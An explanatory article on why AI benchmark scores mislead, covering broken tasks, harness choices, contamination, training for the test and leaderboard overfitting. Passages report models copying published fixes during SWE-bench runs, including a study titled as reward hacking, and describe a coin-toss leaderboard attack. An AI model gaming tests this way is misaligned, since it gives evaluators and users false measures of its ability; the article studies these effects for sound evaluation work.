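OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how the company then audited this benchmark too. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated each of these by running the tests and studying why attempts had failed, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

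The true share could be higher, since neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had let through. But a task can also count as "broken" because of a fault that makes it easier. Besides overly strict tests and vague or misleading descriptions, the reviewers found tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers chose this as the most common fault in 9.4% of all the tasks, while the AI agents put the figure at 4.1%.

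### What 80.3% means if 30% of the tasks are broken

It might seem that a system with 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro must have solved about 80% of the sound tasks. But the score alone doesn't show that. If 70% of the tasks are sound and 30% are broken, then

80.3% = 0.7 × (pass rate on sound tasks) + 0.3 × (pass rate on broken tasks)

and many pairs of values fit:

| Pass rate on sound tasks | Pass rate on broken tasks |
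|---|---|
| 100% | 34% |
| 90% | 58% |
| 80% | 81% |
| 72% | 100% |

The system's real success rate, meaning the share of sound tasks it solves, could therefore be anywhere between about 72% and 100%. At the low end, it fails more than a quarter of the sound tasks and makes up the difference by passing broken ones. Even a perfect programmer could get only 70 points from the sound tasks, so at least 10 of the 80.3 points must come from broken tasks. A system can earn those points by writing an incomplete fix that weak tests accept, guessing an unstated requirement, or remembering the original solution.

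A comparison between two systems is even less reliable. A system that was better at guessing what hidden tests require could score several points higher without being any better at solving well-defined problems. Large differences are more reliable. Over the eight months in which the best score rose by 57 points, broken tasks could have contributed at most 30 of them. Sound tasks contributed at least 27, so the success rate on those tasks rose by at least 39 points.

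### How settings change a score

Even with a perfect grader, the evaluator still has to choose a harness, and that choice can hide a large difference between models. Bjarnason and colleagues compared DeepSWE-preview with the larger Devstral-2 in two harnesses. In R2E-Gym, which DeepSWE-preview's developers had used to train it, the models scored 34.4% and 34.9% respectively. In a simpler harness that the researchers wrote themselves, DeepSWE-preview scored 31.4% and Devstral-2 scored 63.5%, about twice as high.

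Epoch AI considers the harness the most influential choice in setting up tests like SWE-bench Verified. Changing only the harness moved the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 on that test by up to 11%, and that of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15%. Simple question-and-answer tests are less sensitive to how they are set up. Four widely used programs for running GPQA-Diamond word the instructions differently and have default temperatures of 0, 0.5 or 1, but Epoch AI found that such differences had no clear effect on a modern reasoning model.

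Scores also depend on how the evaluator connects to the model. The Chinese company MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a test in which a second model plays the user, between its own programming interface and the standard one that most evaluators use. When Epoch AI tested open models through the different companies that host them, some hosts returned errors or cut answers short, and each failure counted as a wrong answer. One host never received the instruction that sets the model's reasoning effort, so gpt-oss performed the same at all three levels.

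A safety feature can also affect the score. Independent testers of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 found that it refused some test prompts or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, according to *Testing Mythos and Fable, Moving Beyond SWE-bench, Nvidia's Open Contender*. The score would then reflect the performance of both models.

### The dispute over ARC-AGI-3

The best-documented dispute about settings concerns ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar games. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it in one harness and 99.9% in another. Besides accuracy, these scores reflect how many actions a system needs to finish each level, compared with human players.

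The dispute began in July 2026 with an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 7.8% on the official test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the official harness. OpenAI's models write private reasoning before they act. The harness deleted that reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. When the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

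OpenAI changed two settings. The first kept the model's private reasoning from one move to the next. The second, called compaction, replaced old material with a summary when the record grew too long. On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, later tried both approaches on GPT-6 Astra. It used its standard harness and a second one, the Provider Adapter, which has the memory features that OpenAI recommends. ARC Prize published the score and cost at each level of reasoning effort, on games that are not public (costs rounded to the nearest hundred dollars):

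| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

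The adapter gave a higher score at a lower cost than the standard harness in every row. GPT-6 Astra did far better in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the standard harness at maximum effort. Smaller differences in the table are less reliable because ARC Prize bases each score on a single run. The adapter's scores are not good evidence, for example, that high effort is better than maximum. But chance can't plausibly explain a gap of at least 35 points between the adapter and the standard harness in all six rows.

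ARC Prize defends its standard harness on two grounds. First, every model gets the same minimal interface, so differences in scores reflect the models and not the software their makers built around them. Second, the foundation wants to measure progress towards artificial general intelligence, and it believes a generally intelligent system should be able to manage its own notes. It also has evidence that custom harnesses can mislead. In a test with Duke University, as The Decoder reported, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-designed harness, whose designers had supplied much of the skill, and 0% on an unfamiliar game.

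OpenAI argues that the standard harness tests its models under conditions they were never meant for. OpenAI trains the models to use their earlier reasoning, and ChatGPT and Codex let them do so. A customer who wants to know how well a product will work should therefore look at results obtained with that product's settings.

ARC Prize's findings about handmade harnesses are weak evidence against OpenAI here, because keeping a model's reasoning gives the model no information about the games. ARC Prize co-founder Chollet accepted this distinction, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but allowed general features that any customer can use, provided testers report the settings and the cost.

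The argument about comparability is stronger. Once each company's memory features are part of the test, the score no longer measures the model alone. Chollet conceded this, calling it "a potential parity issue". But a shared harness, like unequal tuning of rivals, can also make a comparison unfair if it removes something that one company's models depend on more than another's. The Decoder noted a dispute over whether ARC Prize had connected to OpenAI's model through an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's already offered.

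ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score with labels. A customer choosing a product will find the adapter result more useful, while a researcher who wants to know what changed between two models needs both tested in the same harness. Many reports at the launch of GPT-6 Astra compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's own coverage did this, and points out that the fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%. The score still rises by about 55 points in that comparison, without the new memory features.

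OpenAI's July result of 38.3% is also not directly comparable with the 30.2% that Claude Opus 5 had just scored, because OpenAI ran its own test on the public games, while the Opus 5 figure was official. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) adds that there was time to test that model at only one effort level. NVIDIA later reported 100% for the same Claude model inside its own agent system, AVO, and credited the design of the whole system.

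By November 2026 the test was close to saturation, with ARC Prize's *Results* listing GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the 100% came from the Provider Adapter.

### Scores that changed on launch day

Chance and settings were also at issue when OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI published the announcement, took it down and put it back up with different numbers. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the page:

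| Score | First version | Later that afternoon | Next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, GPT-6 Astra (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| ExploitBench (OpenAI's version), GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
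| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |

An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most tests have a few percentage points of noise, depending on the exact model version, harness and run, and that the company had made corrections to give its best estimates. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, was not surprised, because these details tend to shift in the last days before a launch. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, were more suspicious. They pointed out that a company can quickly rerun tests under different conditions to get better numbers for its marketing, a practice known as benchmaxxing.

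The FrontierMath scores show how much a few problems can matter. On 41 problems, Claude Fable 5.1's three scores correspond to 36, 32 and 34 correct answers, against 40 for GPT-6 Astra. Because GPT-6 Astra missed only one problem, Claude Fable 5.1 can have solved at most one that GPT-6 Astra did not, which makes a paired comparison possible without the item-by-item results. If the two models were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the first 13 to 22% of the time, the second 1 to 2% of the time, and the third 3 to 7% of the time. Within about a day, the published evidence that OpenAI's model was better went from weak to strong to borderline, although both models kept the same names and GPT-6 Astra's score did not change.

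Forlini's comparison does not show that OpenAI was trying to mislead anyone. The company reversed several of the changes that had favoured it, and it raised the scores of two Anthropic models on HealthBench Professional, a medical test. It also told Forlini that it might restore the 5.5% score for GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitBench, because the 11.5% came from an effort level that customers could not buy. Another change may have come simply from choosing a different effort setting. A draft that OpenAI sent to journalists listed GPT-6 Astra at 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, which is ARC Prize's figure for maximum effort, while the published page listed 99.99%, which is close to ARC Prize's figure for high effort.

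The hallucination rate is harder to assess. Reuel and Hardy noted that OpenAI's technical document for the model doesn't give the number of items in that test. Without that number, an outsider can't calculate a standard error or tell whether the brief fall from 4.2% to 2% was larger than chance would produce. Chen suggested that companies state what they changed in a test whenever they revise a published score.

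## Test answers in training data and training for the test

A model can also score well on a test because of what it saw in training or what it finds during the test. For a bug report in SWE-bench Verified, the model's training data may have included the report or the published fix, which is called contamination. The developer may have trained the model on thousands of similar reports in the same format, but not on this one, which is called training for the test. Or the model may find the published fix during the test, on the web or in the project's own files. Any of these can raise the score by more than it raises the model's skill at fixing bugs. They need different remedies, because cleaning the training data doesn't stop the model from downloading a fix during the test, and keeping the test items secret doesn't stop a developer from training on close imitations.

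### How researchers detect contamination

A developer can search the training data for text that also appears in the test. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks that meant the same thing in different words. The comparison left out the benchmarks' reference answers, so it could not detect a training task that gave away an answer without resembling the question.

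Many searches for test items in training data look only for identical text, so they are easy to evade. *BAITBENCH* (2026) cites Yang and colleagues, who found that such searches miss paraphrased test items, and Matton and colleagues, who found that test content can reach a model through datasets derived from a benchmark. Outsiders usually can't search the training data because most AI companies keep it private.

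A canary string is a long random sequence of characters that a benchmark's makers put in their files so that developers can discard any document containing it from their training data. But people often copy test items without the string, and the filter misses those copies. A model that can reproduce the string has almost certainly trained on a document that included it, though that document may not have contained any test items. OpenAI recommends strict filtering by canary strings and password protection for test files posted online.

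An outsider can also give a model the beginning of a test item and ask for the rest. If the model reproduces arbitrary wording exactly, it probably remembers the text, though a match can mislead when the rest of the item is easy to guess. A failure to reproduce the text proves little, since a model can benefit from text it can't recite, and developers can train models not to recite.

A statistical test uses the order of the items. In many benchmarks this order is arbitrary, so a model that has never seen the file should find the published order no more probable than any other. The tester calculates the probability that the model assigns to the whole file in its published order, then does the same for *m* random orders. If *k* of the random orders are at least as probable as the published one, then

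*p* = (*k* + 1) / (*m* + 1)

If a model gives the published order a higher probability than each of 99 random orders, *p* is 0.01, meaning that an uncontaminated model would produce such a result only one time in a hundred. Unlike the other methods, this one therefore has a known rate of false alarms. But it requires the model's word probabilities, which many companies don't provide. It can miss contamination if the model was trained on the items in another order, on only a few of them, or on the file just once among trillions of words. It also gives false alarms if the benchmark's makers sorted the items, for example by topic, because any good model would give a sensible order a higher probability.

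### OpenAI's probe of SWE-bench Verified

In its 2026 review of SWE-bench Verified, which found the faulty tests, OpenAI also looked for contamination. It had become suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of these came from Django, a toolkit for building websites. The hidden tests required a setting named `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added a setting of that name around version 4.1 or 4.2, and included it.

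OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about every task in the benchmark: GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 received each task's ID, description, tests and official fix. It had 15 turns to draw out details and could change its approach after each reply. A judge model rated how much new information about the task each reply contained. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much, and OpenAI manually reviewed the examples it published.

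GPT-5.2 received the ID of a Django task and a hint, which was part of a sentence about not querying the database when the username is missing. It named the right class and method and wrote the condition that the official fix had added. That condition also covers a missing password, which the hint had not mentioned. Gemini 3 Flash received only the ID of another Django task and reproduced details of the task description, the corrected pattern for valid usernames and the line numbers of the change.

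The published example from Claude Opus 4.5 is weaker evidence. For a task from the astronomy library Astropy, Claude named the correct file and function and quoted a comment and the four lines of code below it. The official fix deletes those lines, so they were in Astropy before the fix, and a model taking the test receives them anyway. Claude had clearly memorised some of Astropy's code, but the example doesn't show that it had memorised the fix.

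OpenAI concluded that all three models had seen at least some of the tasks and solutions in training. It reported that models are more likely to solve tasks they have seen, but did not publish how many tasks each model could recall or how much this had raised their scores. The 31 nearly impossible tasks account for 6.2 percentage points of GPT-5.2's score. The model may have guessed correctly on some of them, and memory may also have helped it with ordinary tasks, so the true inflation could be smaller or larger.

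The probe can't rank the three models by contamination either, because they probably differ in general capability, as OpenAI acknowledges. It is more useful for comparing benchmarks. On SWE-Bench Pro, the same procedure found fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

### Training for the test

A model can gain an advantage on a benchmark without being trained on any of its test items. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) lists several ways of doing this that had become common by late 2023. Some developers added question-and-answer material to their models' general training text. Google and Meta chose the training data mixtures for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by checking which mixtures scored best on benchmarks.

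To measure the effect, the researchers tested 56 base models, which are models that have not yet had the extra training that turns them into assistants. They used GSM8K and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, and fitted this equation to the scores:

*A* = *α* max(0, log *C* − *c*) + *θN* + *r* + *ε*

Here *A* is accuracy, *C* is the computing power used in training, and *r* is the accuracy of random guessing. Scores stay at *r* until log *C* reaches the threshold *c*, then rise at the rate *α*. *N* is 1 for models from after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, and *ε* is noise. *θ* is the lead of newer models over older ones that used the same computing power, and it was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

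The researchers then fine-tuned every model, training it further on a smaller, specialised dataset. For MMLU they used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. Afterwards *θ* was small and no longer statistically significant. The older models had gained far more from the extra training, presumably because the newer ones had already received similar training.

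A second experiment changed the format of the questions. ARC Challenge (school-level questions unrelated to Chollet's puzzles) and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, usually don't show the model a list of options. Instead, the evaluator checks which answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant lead when scored this way. When the researchers rewrote the same questions in MMLU's format, with all the options listed, newer models led by roughly as much as on MMLU. Their lead on MMLU also disappeared when the options were removed. Memorised answers can't easily explain a lead that depends on the format. The newer models had mainly become better at multiple-choice questions, and did not necessarily have more knowledge.

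The evidence from GSM8K is less clear, because training on hundreds of thousands of mathematics problems can teach a model both mathematics and the format of a test. The newer models may really have been better at mathematics until the older ones were trained on the same problems.

Giving all 56 models the same extra training moved them in the rankings by an average of 7.7 places on GSM8K and 4.8 on MMLU. The largest moves were 21 and 16 places, respectively. Before the extra training, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models looked better than Llama 2, and the older Pythia models did no better than guessing. Afterwards, all three families performed about equally well for the computing power used to train them. A model that scores no better than guessing may therefore be unfamiliar with the task but able to learn it quickly.

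Keeping test items secret gives only partial protection. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that developers' models now appear to be overfitted to the first two ARC-AGI tests, even though official scoring uses unpublished puzzles. The public practice puzzles are too similar to the secret ones. Models receive each puzzle as a grid of digits, which ARC's website shows to people as colours. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think called 3 green and 6 magenta in its reasoning, which matches ARC's colour scheme, although the prompt mentions neither ARC nor colours. The model had evidently trained on a good deal of ARC material. Chollet and colleagues think this helped it, but they could not measure by how much or tell whether it was deliberate.

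### Giving every model the same training

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues doubted that anyone could ban or reliably detect training for the test, so they proposed giving every model the same training before testing it. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt tried this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2026). They fine-tuned each model separately for each benchmark, on up to 50,000 training examples, then ranked the models on that benchmark's test items.

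They compared rankings with Kendall's *τ*, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

| Rankings compared | *τ*, models as released | *τ*, after equal training |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of benchmarks, on average | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| NQ-Open, a question-answering test, with each of the others, on average | 0.23 | 0.74 |
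| The two mathematics tests with each other | 0.55 | 0.84 |

If there are no ties, a rise from 0.52 to 0.76 means that two benchmarks rank 88% of pairs of models in the same order, up from 76%. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

Rankings can agree with one another and still be wrong, for example if they all favour models that happen to respond well to fine-tuning. To check this, Zhang and colleagues measured how well each base model, before any fine-tuning, predicted texts from 2025, which none of the models could have seen. The resulting ranking agreed well with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning (average *τ* = 0.78), so fine-tuning alone did not produce the order.

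The result also bears on whether a general ability underlies benchmark scores. A single factor accounted for 70% of the variation in the original scores and 86% after equal training. Some of a model's apparent special strengths may therefore reflect better preparation for certain tests. But the factor also rose with the computing power used in training, so the more consistent ranking may partly reflect differences in that power.

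This method is hard to apply to the systems that people most want to compare. Outsiders can't easily fine-tune some companies' models, and the largest model in the study had 14 billion parameters. Many newer benchmarks also come without training examples, and the choice of substitute can affect accuracy. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small model on several sets of reasoning examples, and its accuracy on 500 problems from MATH varied by more than 16% depending on the set.

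Wang and Heckel propose a method that needs only one question with a known answer. They first train the model on that question to teach it the format. The model then answers each of the benchmark's own questions many times, and the training rewards whichever answer it gives most often, without using the correct answers. Because this resembles training on the test, they also trained models on half of the MATH problems and tested them on the other half. The scores on the two halves were nearly the same.

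They applied the method to the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to versions of it that other researchers had fine-tuned for reasoning. The developers of those versions had reported an average lead of 27 points over the base model, but almost all of it vanished. One exception, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, had been trained on the output of a much stronger model and stayed ahead. Further training can therefore add lasting ability, but an ordinary score doesn't distinguish that ability from familiarity with the test.

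Equal training could also change developers' incentives. *Leaderboard Incentives* analyses benchmarks as a game between developers. A Nash equilibrium is a situation in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Under current rules the game has none, so some developer always has a reason to adjust its training to the test again. With equal training before the test, and under some mild conditions, the game has exactly one equilibrium, which ranks the models by their underlying quality.

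### Answers found during the test

IQuestLab, the AI research division of a Beijing hedge fund, released a programming model called IQuest-Coder on 1 January 2026 and reported that it scored 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified, ahead of much larger models. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* recounts that a developer known as Xeophon found that the test environment held each project's complete history, including changes made after the bug report. The model had looked up some of the fixes in that history.

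According to *IQuest-Coder-V1* (2026), a technical review of the model, IQuestLab had used an outdated copy of the test environment. IQuestLab reran the test in the official environment and published a corrected score of 76.2%, which moved the model from 4 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 1 point behind. The drop of 5.2 points, or 26 tasks, is not an exact measure of the leak, because two runs of an unchanged system can differ by nearly as much and the model could probably have solved some of the tasks whose fixes it looked up.

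A larger study shows that the number of lookups can differ widely from the rise in the score. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain, who works at the programming-tool company Cursor, used an AI system to classify 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-Bench Pro tasks. In 63% of the successful attempts, Claude found the existing fix, most often on the public web, rather than working it out.

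Jain then removed the projects' history and blocked nearly all internet access. Claude's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, a drop of about 100 tasks. It had copied the fix in about 400 tasks in the first run, so it could apparently solve roughly three-quarters of those by itself. Even this drop may slightly overstate how much copying raised the score, because the restrictions also cut Claude off from documentation that a programmer could fairly use.

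The effect varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, lost less than 1 point on SWE-Bench Pro, while Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a related test, Composer 2.5 went from ninth to last among 18 combinations of model and effort setting. Cursor has an interest in these results because it runs a rival benchmark built from private code, the kind Jain recommends. But Cursor's own model lost the most in the study, which makes the results more believable.

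This leak is much easier to close than the other two. Epoch AI blocks network access and deletes all project history after the original bug report, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. SWE-bench's makers have since removed the later history from their official test environments too.

### Whether practice is legitimate learning

People usually learn something by practising for an examination, and few would call it cheating. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues make a similar point with the 1968 Olympics, held in Mexico City at 2,340 metres. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage, but the organisers did not forbid such training, and athletes came to regard it as an excellent way to prepare.

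This defence works well when the test consists of the same work the model will do. Suppose a hospital wants a model to sort radiology reports into fixed categories, and tests candidates on a random sample of its own reports. Training a model on thousands of similar reports improves both its test score and its work for the hospital. The hospital has no reason to object, as long as the test reports were not in the training data.

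Training for the test works less well when the test stands for something wider. People read MMLU scores as a measure of knowledge, and hardly anyone needs a model to choose between four options. Changing the format showed that practice with multiple-choice questions had raised those scores without a matching rise in knowledge. An evaluator can look for this by testing the same ability in a form the developer did not prepare for. If training for GSM8K also improves a model's results on unfamiliar kinds of mathematics, the training has taught the model some mathematics.

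Which score is most useful also depends on how a buyer plans to use the model. Someone who will use it as it comes should look at its ordinary score, because any practice it has had is part of the product. Zhang and colleagues agree that direct testing is right for this purpose. A company that plans to fine-tune the model on its own data would learn more from scores measured after all the models have had equal training, since it can supply the missing practice itself.

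Looking up an answer can be legitimate for the same reason. A programmer who finds that someone has already fixed a bug, and applies that fix, has done the job well. Jain accepts that some tests should allow this, provided that whoever reports the score explains the setup. But a score that depends on published fixes is a poor guide for a company that wants a model to repair its private software, because the model will have to handle bugs that nobody has fixed yet.

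## Repeated use of one test set and picking the best result

A developer can overfit to a test without seeing its answers, as long as the organisers return a score for each submission. If the developer changes one answer from "yes" to "no" and the score rises, the right answer was "no". A developer who submits many times and keeps every change that raises the score can build up gains that don't carry over to new items. Researchers call this adaptive overfitting.

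A model depends on the test items as soon as its developer starts choosing between versions by their test scores. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) points out that this happens even when the test set is hidden and the training data is clean.

### How far a score can be off

Suppose a system would answer a share *a* of all possible items correctly, and it scores *â* on *n* items drawn at random. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits the chance of a large error:

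Pr(|*â* − *a*| > *ε*) ≤ 2 exp(−2*ε*²*n*)

With 1,000 items, the right-hand side falls to 5% at *ε* = 0.043, so one system's score lies within 4.3 percentage points of its true accuracy at least 95% of the time.

Now suppose the organisers test *k* systems. Each has at most the chance above of a misleading score, and the chance that at least one score misleads is no greater than the sum:

Pr(at least one of the *k* scores is off by more than *ε*) ≤ 2*k* exp(−2*ε*²*n*)

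The 95% margin grows from 4.3 to 6.8 points for 250 systems and to only 9.4 points for a million, because it grows with the square root of the logarithm of *k*. A large number of submissions is therefore not a problem in itself.

But this calculation treats each system as fixed and the items as random, so it assumes that nobody used the test items to choose the systems. When a developer designs a second system after seeing the first one's score, the second system depends partly on those particular items, and the inequality no longer applies to it. A valid bound would have to count every system the developer might have submitted under every possible sequence of scores, which can be an enormous number.

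### Winning with coin tosses

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that exploits this gap and requires no knowledge of the subject. On a test of 1,000 yes/no items, a version of it works as follows:

1. Fill in 250 answer sheets by tossing a coin for every item, and submit them all.
2. Take each sheet that scored under 50% and reverse all its answers.
3. For each item, choose the answer that most of the 250 sheets now give, and submit the result.

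A random sheet scores 50% on average, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√*n*), or 1.58 points. Reversing a sheet that scored 48.4% gives one that scores 51.6%. After step 2, every sheet scores at least 50%, and the average score is 1.58 × √(2/π) = 1.26 points above 50%. Each sheet now has a probability of about 0.5126 of being right about any given item.

That is a tiny advantage, but the majority vote combines 250 of them. The average number of correct votes on an item is 250 × 0.5126, or about 128, with a standard deviation of 7.9. The majority is right when the number exceeds 125, which happens about 65% of the time. In general, the expected score is about

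Φ(√(2*k* / (π*n*)))

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below *z* standard deviations from its mean.

| Random sheets submitted | Expected score of the majority sheet on this test | Expected score on new items |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53% | 50% |
| 50 | 57% | 50% |
| 250 | 65% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 79% | 50% |

Blum and Hardt's own version discards the sheets that score under half instead of reversing them. It would reach about 61% with 250 sheets.

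The earlier bound holds for the 250 random sheets, since nobody used any scores to write them. It fails only for the last sheet, so a single round of feedback is enough to break it. It fails there because the attacker keeps or reverses each of the 250 sheets, which gives 2²⁵⁰ possible final sheets. Replacing *k* with that number widens the margin to 30 points, so an error of 15 points is no longer surprising.

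Blum and Hardt simulated their attack under the rules of Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions. Of 12,000 hidden answers, 4,000 counted towards the public leaderboard. The attack's public score kept climbing, while its score on the other 8,000 stayed at chance. Kaggle rounds scores to five decimal places, but rounding gives little protection unless it is to about the nearest 1/√*n* for *n* items, or 1.6 percentage points for 4,000. Kaggle's more effective defence is to decide the final ranking on answers that weren't used for the public scores.

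Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, proved that the worst possible bias from reusing a test set is smaller when each item has many possible answers. This reduces the worst case for ImageNet, where a system chooses among 1,000 categories.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to give developers less feedback. Their algorithm, the Ladder, keeps a record *R* of the best score so far and uses a fixed margin *η*. For each submission, it does the following:

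1. Calculate the score on the hidden items.
2. If the score is higher than *R* + *η*, replace *R* with the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of *η*.
3. Report *R*.

If the record is 70% and the margin is 2 points, a submission that scores 71.5% gets the reply "70%", and one that scores 73.6% gets "74%". The developer therefore cannot collect the small, lucky gains that the majority vote depends on.

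The Ladder guarantees only that *R* is close to the true accuracy of the best system submitted so far. It doesn't give an accurate score for every submission. After *k* submissions,

Pr(|best true accuracy − *R*| > *ε* + *η*) ≤ exp(−2*ε*²*n* + (1/*η* + 2) log(4*k*/*η*) + 1)

This holds however the developer chooses the submissions. The record can rise only about 1/*η* times, so a short list of when it rose, and to what values, describes all the feedback. The number of possible histories is therefore small enough to count every system that could have resulted from them. A smaller margin *η* makes the reported score more precise but allows more histories. With the best choice of *η*, the error grows no faster than (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3), compared with √(*k*/*n*) for an ordinary leaderboard under attack.

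Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle competition through a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin. The top ten hardly changed. The competition had little overfitting to begin with, so the replay shows that the Ladder does no harm, but not that it reduces overfitting.

The guarantee is weak on tests of ordinary size. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), keeping the error to one percentage point requires about a million items. A cheat can also reset the record by opening a new account for each submission. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attack that works within one account. The attacker submits many simple models, each using one feature of the data, and keeps the feature behind the last jump in the record. The attacker then tries adding each remaining feature to the one kept, and repeats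 the process. In a demonstration on shuffled answers, where no feature could have any real value, this selected ten features that matched the hidden answers by chance.

An even stricter rule is to report only whether a submission beat the record. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tried this with AI agents that built and improved machine learning models on their own. The agents did at least as well with these yes/no replies as with full scores. With 5,000 test items, 50 submissions and up to seven improvements, the guaranteed margin of error was 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 points for the seventh. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) applies a similar method to agents that modify themselves and reuse one benchmark to decide which changes to keep.

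### Rebuilding ImageNet

The coin-toss attack shows what could happen, but most researchers are not trying to cheat. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) measured what had happened after almost ten years of intense competition on two image benchmarks. They built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories.

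The researchers followed the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took pictures from the same photo-sharing site, Flickr, and from a similar period. At least ten paid workers judged whether each picture showed the right category, using instructions based on the original ones. The new test sets had 10,000 pictures for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10. The researchers then tested existing models on both sets.

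| Test and model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AutoAugment PyramidNet | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, CudaConvNet | 88.5% | 77.5% | 30 | 30 |
| ImageNet, PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet, NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

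Every model did worse on the new pictures, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The ImageNet drop is too large to be due to chance, because the margin of error on 10,000 pictures is about one point. Either the models had overfitted to the old pictures or the new ones were harder.

Recht and colleagues tested for overfitting by comparing older and newer models. The newer models had benefited from more years of tuning on the same test set, so overfitting should have made their accuracy fall more on new test sets. Instead it fell less, and each point gained on the original test went with a gain of 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test.

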